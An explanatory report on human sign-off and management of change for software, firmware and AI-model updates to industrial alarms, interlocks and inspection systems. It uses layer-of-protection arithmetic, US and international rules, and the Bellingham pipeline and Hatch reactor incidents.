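# Human sign-off for updates to industrial alarms, interlocks and inspection systems

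## The alarms and interlocks that protect an industrial plant

Industrial plants rely on alarms, interlocks and inspection systems to keep faults from becoming accidents. An alarm alerts a person to a problem that needs a timely response. An interlock is logic that automatically blocks an action or forces a safe state. Inspection systems look for defects in a plant's products or in its own vessels and pipes. Software now runs much of this equipment, and vendors keep issuing updates for years after installation. Human sign-off means that a named, competent person approves a specific update before it goes into service. What that person has to judge depends on how the safeguards work together, as the example of excess pressure in a chemical reactor shows.

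### Four layers between a reactor and an accident

A chemical reactor is a closed vessel in which substances react, often giving off heat. If the cooling fails, or a valve that should release gas sticks shut, the pressure rises. Sound vessels can withstand some excess pressure. Manufacturers test them at 130 or 150 percent of the pressure at which the relief valve opens, and Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, expect large leaks only above about 200 percent. They expect rupture at three to four times the vessel's maximum working pressure. The best protection is a process that cannot reach such pressures, so the international standard IEC 61511, published in Britain as BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), prefers inherently safe design. Where such a design is impossible or impractical, engineers add layers of protection.

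Ordinary control comes first. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a valve moves to correct the difference. The controller may be a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer whose memory holds the user's own instructions for logic, timing and regulation. On a large site, many local controllers work under a distributed control system, in which a supervisory level sends them targets and collects their data. (Both descriptions follow NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute.)

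Plants normally design their control systems "to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents", according to *Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Accidents often start when these systems fail. In *Control systems*, HSE accepts no claimed failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 failures a year, for a control system without a safety rating. In training slides for Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, the consultancy Kenexis rounds this to one control-loop failure in ten years.

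When control fails and the pressure passes a limit, an alarm sounds. *Alarm Management*, a guide to the alarm standards by the safety consultancy exida, defines an alarm strictly. The signal must reach the control-room operator, so a message to a maintenance engineer does not qualify. It must also indicate a problem, not a normal state such as a closed valve, and require a timely response. The current international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers every alarm that reaches the operator through the control system, including those that come from the safety system.

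An alarm cannot correct a dangerous pressure by itself, so HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* defines the safeguard as the whole chain: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the person, and the valve or switch that the person operates. Kenexis allows credit for the chain only if someone is always present where the alarm sounds, has training and a written procedure, and has roughly 20 minutes before conditions become hazardous. Even in a well-designed system, HSE assumes that the person fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred at best.

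Much of the chain consists of settings. These include the alarm limit, filters, timers, deadbands (margins that keep a reading near its limit from setting off the same alarm repeatedly), and rules that suppress certain alarms during startup or while a unit is out of service. Engineers need these settings to keep a flood of alarms from overwhelming the control-room operator, but a wrong value in any of them can also silence a needed alarm.

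If nobody responds in time, an interlock detects the high pressure and, in this reactor, shuts off the feed. HSE uses "interlock" more narrowly, for logic that prevents a dangerous action, and calls logic that forces a shutdown a "trip". The difference matters at restart because an interlock clears itself and a trip normally should not. In wider use, "interlock" covers both. For example, AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists automatic safety functions as "interlocks" in its standard textbook on protection layers.

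The reactor's interlock is part of a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that is separate from ordinary control and brings the process to a safe state. The system usually performs several functions, each protecting against a particular hazard. In an example from the Purdue University slides, three transmitters measure the pressure in a distillation column. When any two read too high, the logic closes two fuel valves, either of which is enough to remove the heat. A single faulty transmitter therefore cannot disable the function or shut the plant down unnecessarily.

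Engineers rate a function of this kind by its probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it does not work on the occasion when the process needs it. Bands of that probability make up the safety integrity levels:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function cuts risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
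| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The level applies to the complete function, from sensor to valve. HSE requires the plant to confirm that the whole function reaches its level, even if a vendor has certified one component. According to AIChE, a level 1 function typically has a single sensor, logic processor and valve, while a level 3 function needs several of each.

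The last protection is the relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. It contains no software. The originators of the method once used a failure probability of 0.001 for it in an example, but the committee behind a newer handbook later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more realistic. Bridges and colleagues report that many relief valves have a manual block valve in the same line for maintenance. Several companies found that staff had left this valve closed by mistake 1 to 4 percent of the time, even with a tag certifying that it was open. The committee therefore set the failure probability at 0.1 for relief valves with a block valve until a site can prove a lower one.

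### The arithmetic

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, combines these figures by multiplication. Suppose that ordinary control lets the reactor's pressure rise dangerously 0.1 times a year, that the alarm response fails 1 time in 10, and that the interlock fails 1 time in 100, the weakest performance that still counts as level 2. Leaving out the relief valve, the accident rate is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

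That is one accident in 10,000 years. No single reactor will run that long, but an industry with a thousand such reactors should expect one accident every ten years.

The calculation covers only the protection that a software update could alter, so it leaves out the relief valve. Including the valve, with a failure probability of 0.01, would lower the rate to one in a million years. Real plants need rates about that low. The sample targets in the Purdue University slides are one in 100,000 years for an event that kills one person and one in a million years for an event that kills several. The alarm and interlock alone would not meet either target.

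The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The interlock's 0.01 must be its chance of failing when the alarm response has already failed. If each layer keeps its own failure rate but every fault that disables the interlock also silences the alarm, both fail together 1 time in 100 instead of 1 time in 1,000, and the accident rate rises to one in 1,000 years. The alarm then adds no protection beyond the interlock's, though separate tests of the two layers would still give failure rates of 0.1 and 0.01. Bridges and colleagues consider independence fundamental to LOPA. Without it, they say, LOPA cannot be used, and analysts must use heavier methods, such as fault trees, that model shared causes explicitly.

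Layers must also be independent of the initial failure. In the distillation column example, a faulty control loop drives a valve toward its closed position and the pressure rises. Kenexis gives no credit to the control system's own interlock or to the control-room operator's response, following the course's rule against relying on equipment from the failed loop. With credit for only the relief valve, the explosion frequency is one in 1,000 years. The target is one in 100,000 years, so the safety instrumented system has to reduce the frequency by another factor of 100.

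The reactor's alarm counts in the calculation only if it avoids this trap. If it passes through the same distributed control system as the failed pressure loop, it needs its own sensor, processor and input and output cards. Under the second edition of IEC 61511, an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, as Derbyshire (2016) explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*. Such a system can supply at most one layer of protection if it was the source of the hazard, and two otherwise. People share faults as well, so Bridges and colleagues would count any one shift or work team only once per scenario.

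In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a US oversight body, told the Department of Energy about two flawed safety decisions by the contractor building a nuclear waste treatment plant. In both cases, the contractor had specified protection layers that were not independent of the event they guarded against, although the project's own requirements prohibited this.

Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts take individual figures from a published list and never check that their own equipment achieves them. Calculations for safety instrumented systems often cover only the instruments, leaving out the chance that someone forgets to remove a bypass or miscalibrates several sensors in the same way. By their account, this omission can make a function that performs at level 1 look like level 3. Even when analysts follow every rule, the result is accurate only to within an order of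 magnitude.

### Why safety is separate from control

Safety functions used to be independent of process control because the two ran on different hardware. Plants controlled their processes with pneumatic controllers, one for each loop, and put safety functions on hardwired relays, as the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* recounts. Programmable logic controllers began to replace the relays in the late 1960s, and distributed control systems began to replace the single-loop controllers in the 1970s. Once both control and safety ran on software, some engineers concluded that one system could handle both.

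In *The evolution of plant automation*, Summers argues that plants cannot rely on modern control systems for control and safety together, even though these systems are far more robust than their predecessors. One of the safety system's main purposes is to respond when ordinary control fails. If control and safety run on the same processor or the same code, the fault that raises the pressure can also stop the interlock from acting. Where a hazard needs more than one electronic protection system, HSE also recommends that these differ in technology, manufacturer or software as necessary, because two identical systems may contain the same mistake.

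In practice the separation has become less complete. Safety instrumented systems historically had no connection to the rest of the control system, but NIST describes newer integrated designs that exchange data with ordinary control and may come as a single device from one vendor. These designs must still comply with IEC 61511, and they let control-room operators see what the safety system is doing. However, a single faulty update could also reach the control, alarm and interlock at once, and the reactor calculation would not hold if all three failed together.

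### Inspection

Automated inspection systems check both products and equipment. On a production line, cameras photograph each item and software accepts or rejects it. Elsewhere in the plant, ultrasonic probes and cameras check vessels and pipes for cracks and thinning walls, and software helps pick out the signals an engineer should review.

The reactor example holds only if inspectors have not missed a crack in the vessel. The margins that let a vessel survive a moderate rise in pressure depend on sound steel, and Bridges and colleagues note that nobody knows how a vessel will respond to overpressure if the plant has not inspected and maintained it properly. A cracked vessel might fail at a pressure below the alarm limit, even if every protective layer is working.

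A product defect can be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because some products are safety equipment. A flawed casting that passes inspection at a valve factory may end up in the relief valve on another company's reactor. HSE classes product-quality alarms as general alarms, outside its guidance on major accidents, with a possible exception for pharmaceutical plants.

In inspection software, false rejections are also easier to notice than missed defects. When the software rejects a good part, someone loses money and complains, but a bad part that passes is recorded as a successful inspection. A small change in the score at which the software flags a defect reduces one type of error and increases the other, so a change that produces fewer false rejections can look like an improvement even though it lets more cracks through.

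### Where AI sits in a plant

Machine learning has entered these systems unevenly. The best available map is in guidance from December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, with partners that include agencies from five other countries. They arrange examples by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that numbers a plant's equipment from the sensors upward:

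| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and control-room screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert control-room operators |
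| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored plant data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to support control-room operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and business data |

The examples are a mixture of established and potential uses, and the agencies give no figures for how common each one is. The division between kinds of AI is clear enough, though. Levels 0 to 3 mostly involve predictive models, which take measurements and return a number or a category. Large language models, which produce text in answer to a written request, typically belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant and help engineers plan maintenance. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. That is tolerable in an adviser and hard to reconcile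 with an interlock, which has to do the same thing every time. (The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.)

For alarms and interlocks, levels 1 and 2 matter most. A model that warns control-room operators of failing equipment functions as an alarm, whatever its vendor calls it, and a model in a controller that maintains a safe state is close to an interlock. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, and that some of those devices may need an internet connection to function. An operating company can therefore acquire a model and a standing internet connection by replacing an old controller, without ever deciding to adopt AI.

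## What counts as a change

A replacement controller with a model inside it gets a review only if someone at the plant recognises it as a change. The review procedure, called management of change, is a written process for proposing, assessing, approving and recording a change before anyone makes it. According to AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change*, its purpose is to prevent changes from inadvertently introducing new hazards or unknowingly increasing existing risks. The main rules differ on what triggers the process, and all of them date from a time when most changes were visible.

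### The US rule and its exemption

US law requires management of change at plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). The rule covers processes that contain listed chemicals at or above set thresholds, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It exempts retail facilities and oil and gas drilling, among others.

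Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any such change, the employer must address:

- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also train the affected workers before the process restarts, and update its safety information and operating procedures to match.

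The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Without this exemption, a plant would have to assess every new bolt. But it gives a lot of power to whoever applies it. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2006) considered a facility whose maintenance manager had judged a new part to be a replacement in kind. OSHA answered that paragraph (l) did not require the employer to keep a file proving this, although the employer still had to compile information about the equipment. If the manager was wrong, a later reviewer might find nothing about the replacement in the management of change records.

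Paragraph (l) does not mention software. Other paragraphs require employers to document safety systems, including interlocks, and to maintain controls, including alarms and interlocks. An appendix, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, explicitly counts "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" as equipment changes. The appendix creates no duties, but it is good evidence of how OSHA reads its rule. In it, OSHA also warns that temporary changes have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit.

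### Triggers for safety systems and alarms

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, started from a similar exemption. Its 2004 US version, quoted in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, required procedures for all changes to the system except replacement in kind, which it glossed as "like for like". *The IEC61508 Maintenance and Service Engineer's hymn sheet* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, interprets the phrase strictly. The new component must have the same model number and revision of firmware, the software built into a device. A part that merely seems compatible does not qualify, even with an equivalent certificate, because it may need different testing and maintenance. On this reading a firmware update is never like for like, though under the US rule someone could argue that it still satisfies the design specification.

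The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, added another requirement on management of change. According to the IEC's technical report on the new edition, plants tend to alter existing safety systems piece by piece, so the committee clarified the role of impact analysis, which identifies the safety functions a proposed change could affect. The requirement also covers changes outside the safety system that affect what it has to do. If a plant speeds up its reactor and the pressure can now rise twice as fast, the interlock may have to act sooner, even though the interlock itself hasn't changed.

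The US standard for alarms is ANSI/ISA-18.2, which the IEC adapted into its international standard. Chan (2019), in *Management of Change For Alarm Rationalization*, points out that both make management of change a stage in the life of an alarm system. The IEC standard sets some requirements but no specific procedure, so each operating company has to write its own. Much smaller changes count here than under the other rules, and editing one number is enough to require a review. Brown (2015), in *The importance and role of Management of Change in alarm rationalisation*, lists the items to control for every alarm, including its name, description, priority and deadband, along with the recorded causes, the expected response and the consequence of not responding.

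An inspection model on a production line may fall outside all these rules. It is not part of a safety instrumented system, it does not send alarms to the control-room operator, and the factory may not hold any listed chemicals.

### Why a part number is a poor test for software

For a mechanical part, "same part number, same fit" is a reasonable shortcut. The specification for a gasket gives its size, material and pressure rating, and two gaskets that meet it will behave alike. But a controller's part number mainly identifies the hardware, so two controllers with the same part number, terminals and screens may behave differently if the vendor has loaded different firmware.

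Checking an update against the specification is of limited help, because nobody writes down everything a program does. Suppose the specification for a reactor's pressure alarm gives only the limit at which the alarm must sound. A firmware update then lengthens the smoothing filter on the pressure reading from one second to two minutes. The limit is unchanged, so the new version still meets the specification, and an engineer could in good faith call it a replacement in kind. But when the pressure climbs, the alarm now sounds later, and the control-room operator loses part of the about 20 minutes needed to respond.

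With ordinary software, someone who has both versions of the code can at least compare them and find the altered line. Retraining a model adjusts many parameters at once, and comparing the old and new values does not reveal which inspected parts the new version will judge differently. Two versions can also have the same accuracy score but make different mistakes. Suppose two versions of a defect detector each miss 10 defects in 1,000. If the old version missed ten shallow scratches and the new one misses ten deep cracks, inspection has become much less safe, even though the score and the screen are the same.

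### A definition based on behaviour

The alternative is to define a change by its effect, as anything that could alter when a safeguard acts or how a person responds to it. "When" includes whether it acts at all. Under this definition it does not matter whether the part number stayed the same, or whether the vendor, the plant or the software itself made the change. (The EU's legal term "substantial modification" has a different job, which is to settle who takes on a manufacturer's duties.)

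The US has a precedent for judging a change by its effect. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement programs, addressed how management of change applies when new staffing or organisation may affect a covered process. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the example of a large cut to a maintenance budget, which needs management of change if it forces the plant to alter how often it tests equipment. A change to head-office staff who have nothing to do with operations or maintenance does not need it.

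Nobody can tell whether something counts as a change without first looking at its effects. In *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, ABB, which sells industrial automation, argues that engineers should do an impact analysis even when they expect no effect on safety, because the analysis is how they find out. It says safety engineers often make the mistake of analysing only changes that look important, such as new hardware. ABB wants a competent person or team to record the analysis and an independent one to approve it. If the analysis finds an effect on safety, work goes back to the earliest design stage that the change affects.

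### Hard cases

An operating-system patch counts as a change if the computer runs a safeguard, displays its alarms or communicates with it, even though the patch contains no plant logic. The patch could restart the machine, slow it down or stop another program from working, and any of these could delay an alarm. It is also a computer program revision in OSHA's sense. The review can be short, because the main concern is whether the alarm software still works on the patched system. A patch to an office computer with no connection to a safeguard does not count as a change.

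A new display colour for an alarm counts as a change, even if the sensor and the logic are untouched and the alarm sounds at the same moment. The control-room operator is part of the safeguard and often uses colour to decide which alarm to deal with first. ABB gives this example, saying that plants usually treat changes to control-room screens as unrelated to safety, but that new colours or graphics can impair the response to an important alarm and so undermine the risk reduction the plant claims for it. The IEC alarm standard also covers how alarms appear on screen and has specific requirements for colours that indicate priority. A new background for the shift calendar doesn't count as a change unless it makes an alarm harder to see.

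Bulk clean-ups are a harder case because they are usually a good idea. In alarm rationalisation, engineers review every alarm and remove or downgrade those that need no response, so that the control-room operator can notice the rest. The oil refiner Rompetrol reportedly cut its alarms by over 95 percent. That figure measures how much quieter the control room became, not whether any needed alarms were removed or downgraded too. In the reactor example, removing the pressure alarm would make accidents ten times as frequent.

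An alarm clean-up consists of many changes, and approving the project does not approve each one. Brown estimates that one project can involve tens of thousands, and warns that a single badly modified alarm could cause an incident. He also describes plants that keep alarm records in scattered spreadsheets, where new values overwrite old ones. His company sells alarm databases, but the problem he describes is real. The plant needs to record why it removes each alarm and the consequence of not responding to it. It can review identical nuisance alarms as a group, but any alarm that counts as a layer of protection needs its own decision.

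A retrained defect detector is the clearest case of a change, though perhaps also the one most easily missed. Scilife, a software vendor for the drug and medical device industries, gives the example of a vision system that has inspected vials reliably for a year until a routine supplier update replaces its detection model. The screen may look the same, but the decision logic is no longer the version the manufacturer validated. Scilife considers this a change under Annex 11, the EU's existing rules for computerised systems in drug manufacturing. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies in other industries, because the model decides which parts pass and a new model may pass different ones.

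A vendor that hosts the model on its own servers can replace it without changing anything at the plant, so there is no new part to compare with the old one and no installed file to inspect. The replacement still counts as a change, because it has the same effect on the safeguard as if an engineer had loaded the new model by hand. The US rule requires the employer to consider the effects "prior to any change", which is impossible if the employer learns about the replacement afterwards. An operating company that relies on a hosted model for an alarm or an inspection therefore needs to know which version is running and to hear about a new one in advance. If the vendor will not agree to that, the company should not use the model in a safeguard.

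A prompt is the written instruction given to a language model. Suppose a plant uses such a model to summarise active alarms for the control-room operator, and an engineer adds "keep it short" to its standing instructions. The model's parameters stay the same, but the next summary may leave out an important alarm. Here the standing prompt functions as a program, so editing it is a change. A one-off question is ordinary use, provided the plant has already reviewed the model for questions of that kind. If the model only drafts maintenance emails, editing its prompt would rarely affect a safeguard.

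The definition is hardest to apply to an adaptive model, which keeps learning while in use. Each learning step could alter when the model acts, so each step is a change that nobody has reviewed. One solution is to approve a range in advance. OSHA already lets control-room operators adjust a process freely within established limits and requires management of change only outside them. A plant could likewise let a model tune a controller within a range if a review had shown every value in it to be safe. It is difficult to see how this would work for a defect detector, because learning alters the judgement itself and nobody can list in advance all the judgements the detector might come to make. The practical answer is to freeze the model in service, let a copy learn, and treat the copy as a proposed change.

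Drug regulators have been arguing over the same point. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the EU's draft Annex 22 on AI in drug manufacturing stated that adaptive models should not be used in critical applications. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) objected that allowing only static models would restrict innovation, and asked that adaptive models be allowed if they remain under control and pass a rigorous, risk-based evaluation. The European Medicines Agency began reassessing the restriction and scheduled a workshop for the summer of 2026. ISPE's condition is reasonable, but it will be hard to meet with a model that alters itself between evaluations.

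Finally, the plant may change while the model stays the same. Suppose an inspection model rejects any casting that scores above 0.80 for cracks, and a certain kind of crack usually scores 0.85. The factory fits new lamps, the images come out slightly different, and the same crack now scores 0.75, so the casting passes. No one has updated the model, but its behaviour towards real cracks has changed, so this counts as a change under the definition. This loss of accuracy is called drift.

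When drift starts with a decision, such as the purchase of the lamps, the plant can simply treat the new lamps as a change and include the model in the impact analysis. For safety instrumented systems, the IEC's technical report similarly includes changes that affect the requirements on them. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* notes that feedstock, operating methods and staff also change. A buyer who switches suppliers may not know that a model exists.

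Other drift has no clear starting point. When dust collects on a lens or a sensor ages, no single event prompts anyone to fill in a form, so the plant has to set a limit on a measurement and begin management of change when the measurement passes it. Under IEC 61511, operating companies should already collect performance data on their safety systems, compare the data periodically with the original requirements and correct any deviation. For AI, the European Commission says that the draft Annex 22 covers performance monitoring as well as change control. According to the industry site Qvents, the draft also calls for checks that incoming data still fall within the range the model was meant for. A trigger based on measurement is a weaker protection than the others because the review comes after the behaviour has started to shift.

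### If everything is a change

One objection is that a definition this broad covers everything. A hot day could alter when an alarm sounds, and a new employee may respond to it differently. Reviewing every change would also take too long. If an alarm clean-up involves 20,000 edits and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. People under that pressure find ways around the procedure, and the easiest is to call changes replacements in kind. ABB already sees companies with tight budgets trying to shorten their change management.

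Defining a change as anything outside the conditions already assessed answers part of the objection. If the designers allowed for hot weather, a hot day within their limits is not a change. Neither is a new control-room operator with the training and experience that the original assessment assumed. But the definition still covers more than any plant could study in depth.

A plant can recognise a change without committing to a full study of it. Under OSHA's guidance, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough where the impact is "minor and well understood", provided that the people affected are told. A more complex or significant change may need a formal hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. An engineer can use impact analysis to decide how much review a change needs, first working out which safeguards it could affect, then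 what would happen if one of them acted late, failed to act or misled the person relying on it. This analysis takes a minute for the new background on the shift calendar but may take weeks for a new model that inspects relief-valve castings.

Grading changes by consequence has limits, especially for AI. OSHA's short route is for changes that are both minor and well understood. A retrained model is rarely well understood until someone has tested it on the plant's own cases, even if the vendor calls the update minor and the model's average score has changed little. A low safety integrity level doesn't excuse a plant from the management of change procedure either. The plant still has to do the screening, though the depth of the study can vary. The IEC's technical report calls it a misconception that the management system matters less at level 1 than at level 3, and includes management of change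 among the requirements that are the same for both.

Screening also requires information that the plant may not have. An engineer who knows only that version 4.2 has replaced version 4.1 cannot tell whether the change is minor, and has to either get an explanation from the vendor or assume the change is not minor.

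## How vendor updates bypass plant review

Management of change starts when someone proposes a change. That works for a new valve, which someone has to order and install. But a vendor can update software without anyone at the plant doing anything, and engineers can't judge whether an update is a minor change if they don't know it has happened.

### Five routes into a safeguard

The simplest way for an update to bypass plant review is to install automatically. A program on a plant computer contacts the vendor's server at intervals, downloads and installs anything new, and restarts the machine if necessary. The company's IT department may know the schedule, but the control-room operator often learns of the update only when a screen goes blank. Labs (2021), in *Managing and Surviving Software Updates*, asked automation vendors and engineers how to handle such updates, and several advised against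 automatic Windows updates on production machines. Tony Baker of the controls maker Rockwell Automation warned that updating everything at once could black out every screen in a control room. Turning off Windows updates does not stop all automatic updates, because security software and other programs on the same computer may fetch their own.

Remote vendor service usually begins with a request from the plant. A maintenance engineer reports a fault, and a technician at the vendor's office connects to the controller, loads newer firmware and disconnects. The engineer knows about the session, but if the firmware also changes how the controller smooths its pressure readings, the engineer will find out only by comparing the settings before and after. The next shift may not hear about the session. Bosch Rexroth, which makes machine controls, offers a cloud portal that tracks each controller's state,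 so an engineer could use it to look for software that nobody at the plant had approved.

With a cloud-hosted model, the plant sends measurements or images to the vendor's servers and gets back a score. After the vendor replaces the model, the next image goes to the new one. Nobody at the plant knows unless the vendor announces the change or returns a version number with each score, and the change may not be noticeable in the results. Suppose a foundry inspects 10,000 castings a day, of which 10 have cracks. The old model rejects 9 of the cracked castings and 100 sound ones, for a total of 109 a day. The new model rejects only 7 of the cracked castings and the same 100 sound ones, for a total of 107. Daily totals vary by more than that through chance alone, so the quality manager doesn't notice that three cracked castings now leave the foundry each day instead of one.

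Vendors that host software can still give customers some control over when updates take effect. IFS, which sells cloud software for quality control and supply chains, told Labs that it gives customers in tightly regulated industries a period in which to choose when to adopt an update. For those customers, any change is likely to mean a new outside audit.

A plant that reviews its updates can still miss an AI feature in a routine release. Suppose an engineer reads the release notes, finds a list of bug fixes and one line about better alarm grouping, and approves the release. The new feature is on by default and combines related alarms into a single message, so the control-room operator now sees one line where there used to be five. The operator sees the new screen on the first day, but neither the operator nor the engineer knows which alarms the model will hide until after it has hidden one.

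A bundled model can also be too slow for the computer it runs on. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) discusses vision transformers, which are image models that need a lot of computing power. If such a model takes longer over each image than the production line allows, some items go past uninspected. An update that replaced a model with a slower one could therefore let more defects through, even if the new model was more accurate on the images it examined.

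The last route is through engineering tools, the programs engineers use to write control logic and load it into controllers. An update to the tool may change nothing in the plant at first. But when an engineer corrects one timer months later, the updated tool translates the whole program again for the controller, using slightly different rules. Nobody will know about the other differences this introduces unless someone compares the translated program with the old one. Some tools may also include an AI assistant that drafts logic from a written request. Unless the change request mentions this, a reviewer will assume a colleague wrote the logic.

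In Control Global's *CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Stuxnet demonstrated the cyber fragility of IT and OT*, control-system security consultant Joe Weiss warns that someone could use an engineering workstation to change the settings of both the ordinary control system and the safety system without the control-room operator detecting it. His warning is about attackers, but a faulty tool on the same workstation has the same access.

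### How one update can defeat two layers

The reactor example shows why shared access is dangerous. Suppose the vessel's safe limit is 12 bar, the alarm sounds at 8 bar, and the interlock shuts off the feed at 10 bar. Control and safety run on one vendor's integrated system, and a firmware update restores the system's factory settings.

In the factory settings, the pressure alarm is off, which by itself would make accidents ten times as frequent. But the interlock also no longer protects this vessel, because its trip point is 20 bar and it closes the valve only long after the pressure has passed the safe limit. A technician who checked only whether the interlock trips would still pass it.

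| State of the reactor | Calculation | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and interlock both work | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year | One in 10,000 years |
| No alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year | One in 1,000 years |
| No alarm, and trip point too high | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 per year | One in 10 years |

One mistake by the vendor causes both failures, so they are exactly as likely to occur together as the mistake is to occur. The accident is now a thousand times as likely, and one month in the worst state carries as much risk as about 83 years of normal operation.

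The relief valve, which the update cannot disable, lowers the rate in the worst state to one accident in 1,000 years. That is still 100 times the sample target for an accident that kills one person. A separate safety system with its own settings and updates would have limited the damage to the alarm.

### A database edit on a live pipeline

In June 1999 a steel pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and released about 237,000 gallons (900,000 litres) of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the afternoon in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002).

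The Olympic Pipe Line Company controlled the pipeline with a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which displays pressures and flows and sends commands to distant pumps and valves. Shortly before 3 p.m., an employee began adding two records for pump vibration data to the system's historical database. He was a control-room operator filling in as system administrator and had no formal training in the SCADA software. He added the records to the live system without testing them first, because Olympic had no separate computer for trying out such changes.

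At about 3:10 the computer began to log database errors. The administrator checked his records, found nothing wrong and left the room for about 15 minutes without alerting anyone. Just before 3:19, the control-room operator tried to start a second pump at an unattended station, the usual way to relieve the pressure that built up when deliveries switched from one customer to another. The system did not carry out the command. High pressure at a terminal further up the line then caused a valve to close automatically, which protected the terminal but blocked the pipeline. Behind the valve, the pressure jumped from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch in about a minute, and the pipe burst. Olympic's backup computer had the new records too, because each machine automatically copied database changes to the other.

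The NTSB concluded that the database work probably caused the slowdown, and that the control-room operator could probably have prevented the surge if the system had been responsive. The same valve had closed 41 times in the previous six months, and each time control-room operators had kept the pressure below the level that later broke the pipe.

The database work was only one of five causes the board found. Excavators had gouged the pipe years before, and Olympic decided not to dig it up even though its inspection results justified doing so. The pressure at the break was within the permitted maximum, and the board believed that undamaged pipe would probably have held. A relief valve at the terminal had also come from its vendor in the wrong pressure range, and Olympic's attempt to correct this left it unable to open reliably.

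The evidence against the two records is also circumstantial. The slowdown began minutes after they were entered and ended after a supervisor deleted them. Investigators never found out what was wrong with them, because the deletion destroyed the originals. When Olympic and its contractors later entered faulty records on purpose, they could not reproduce the slowdown. Everyone logged in under the same name, so the system kept no record of who had done what. A plant that gives its vendor's technicians a shared login would also have no record of who did what during a remote service visit.

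This change escaped review for reasons that apply equally to vendor updates, although it didn't come from a vendor. It was small, the software allowed it, and a table of vibration data seemed to have nothing to do with pressure. In *Safety Recommendation*, a letter to the federal pipeline regulator, the NTSB asked for an advisory telling pipeline companies to test such changes on an off-line workstation first.

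### An office computer and a nuclear reactor

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network. Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and that the update was meant to synchronise data between them. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. By Krebs's account, the safety systems misinterpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the reactor down. The shutdown lasted 48 hours.

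The plant's first notice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggests that the drop was real. According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the reactor lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces the water it boils off. The water fell to about 60 inches below the instruments' zero mark, roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Backup systems restored the level, but staff had to control one of them manually when its flow began to oscillate. The plant was still investigating the cause and did not mention an update. Perhaps the reset interrupted the feedwater and the safety systems then reacted to a real drop, which would reconcile the two accounts.

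Krebs does not mention any review of how the update might affect the control system. The engineer who installed it did not know that it synchronised the two networks, or that a restart on one side would force a reset on the other. Colleagues looking for security weaknesses had already discovered that the networks were communicating, but had not yet fixed the problem. An impact analysis could therefore have identified the risk from information the company already had, but only if someone had thought an office computer needed one.

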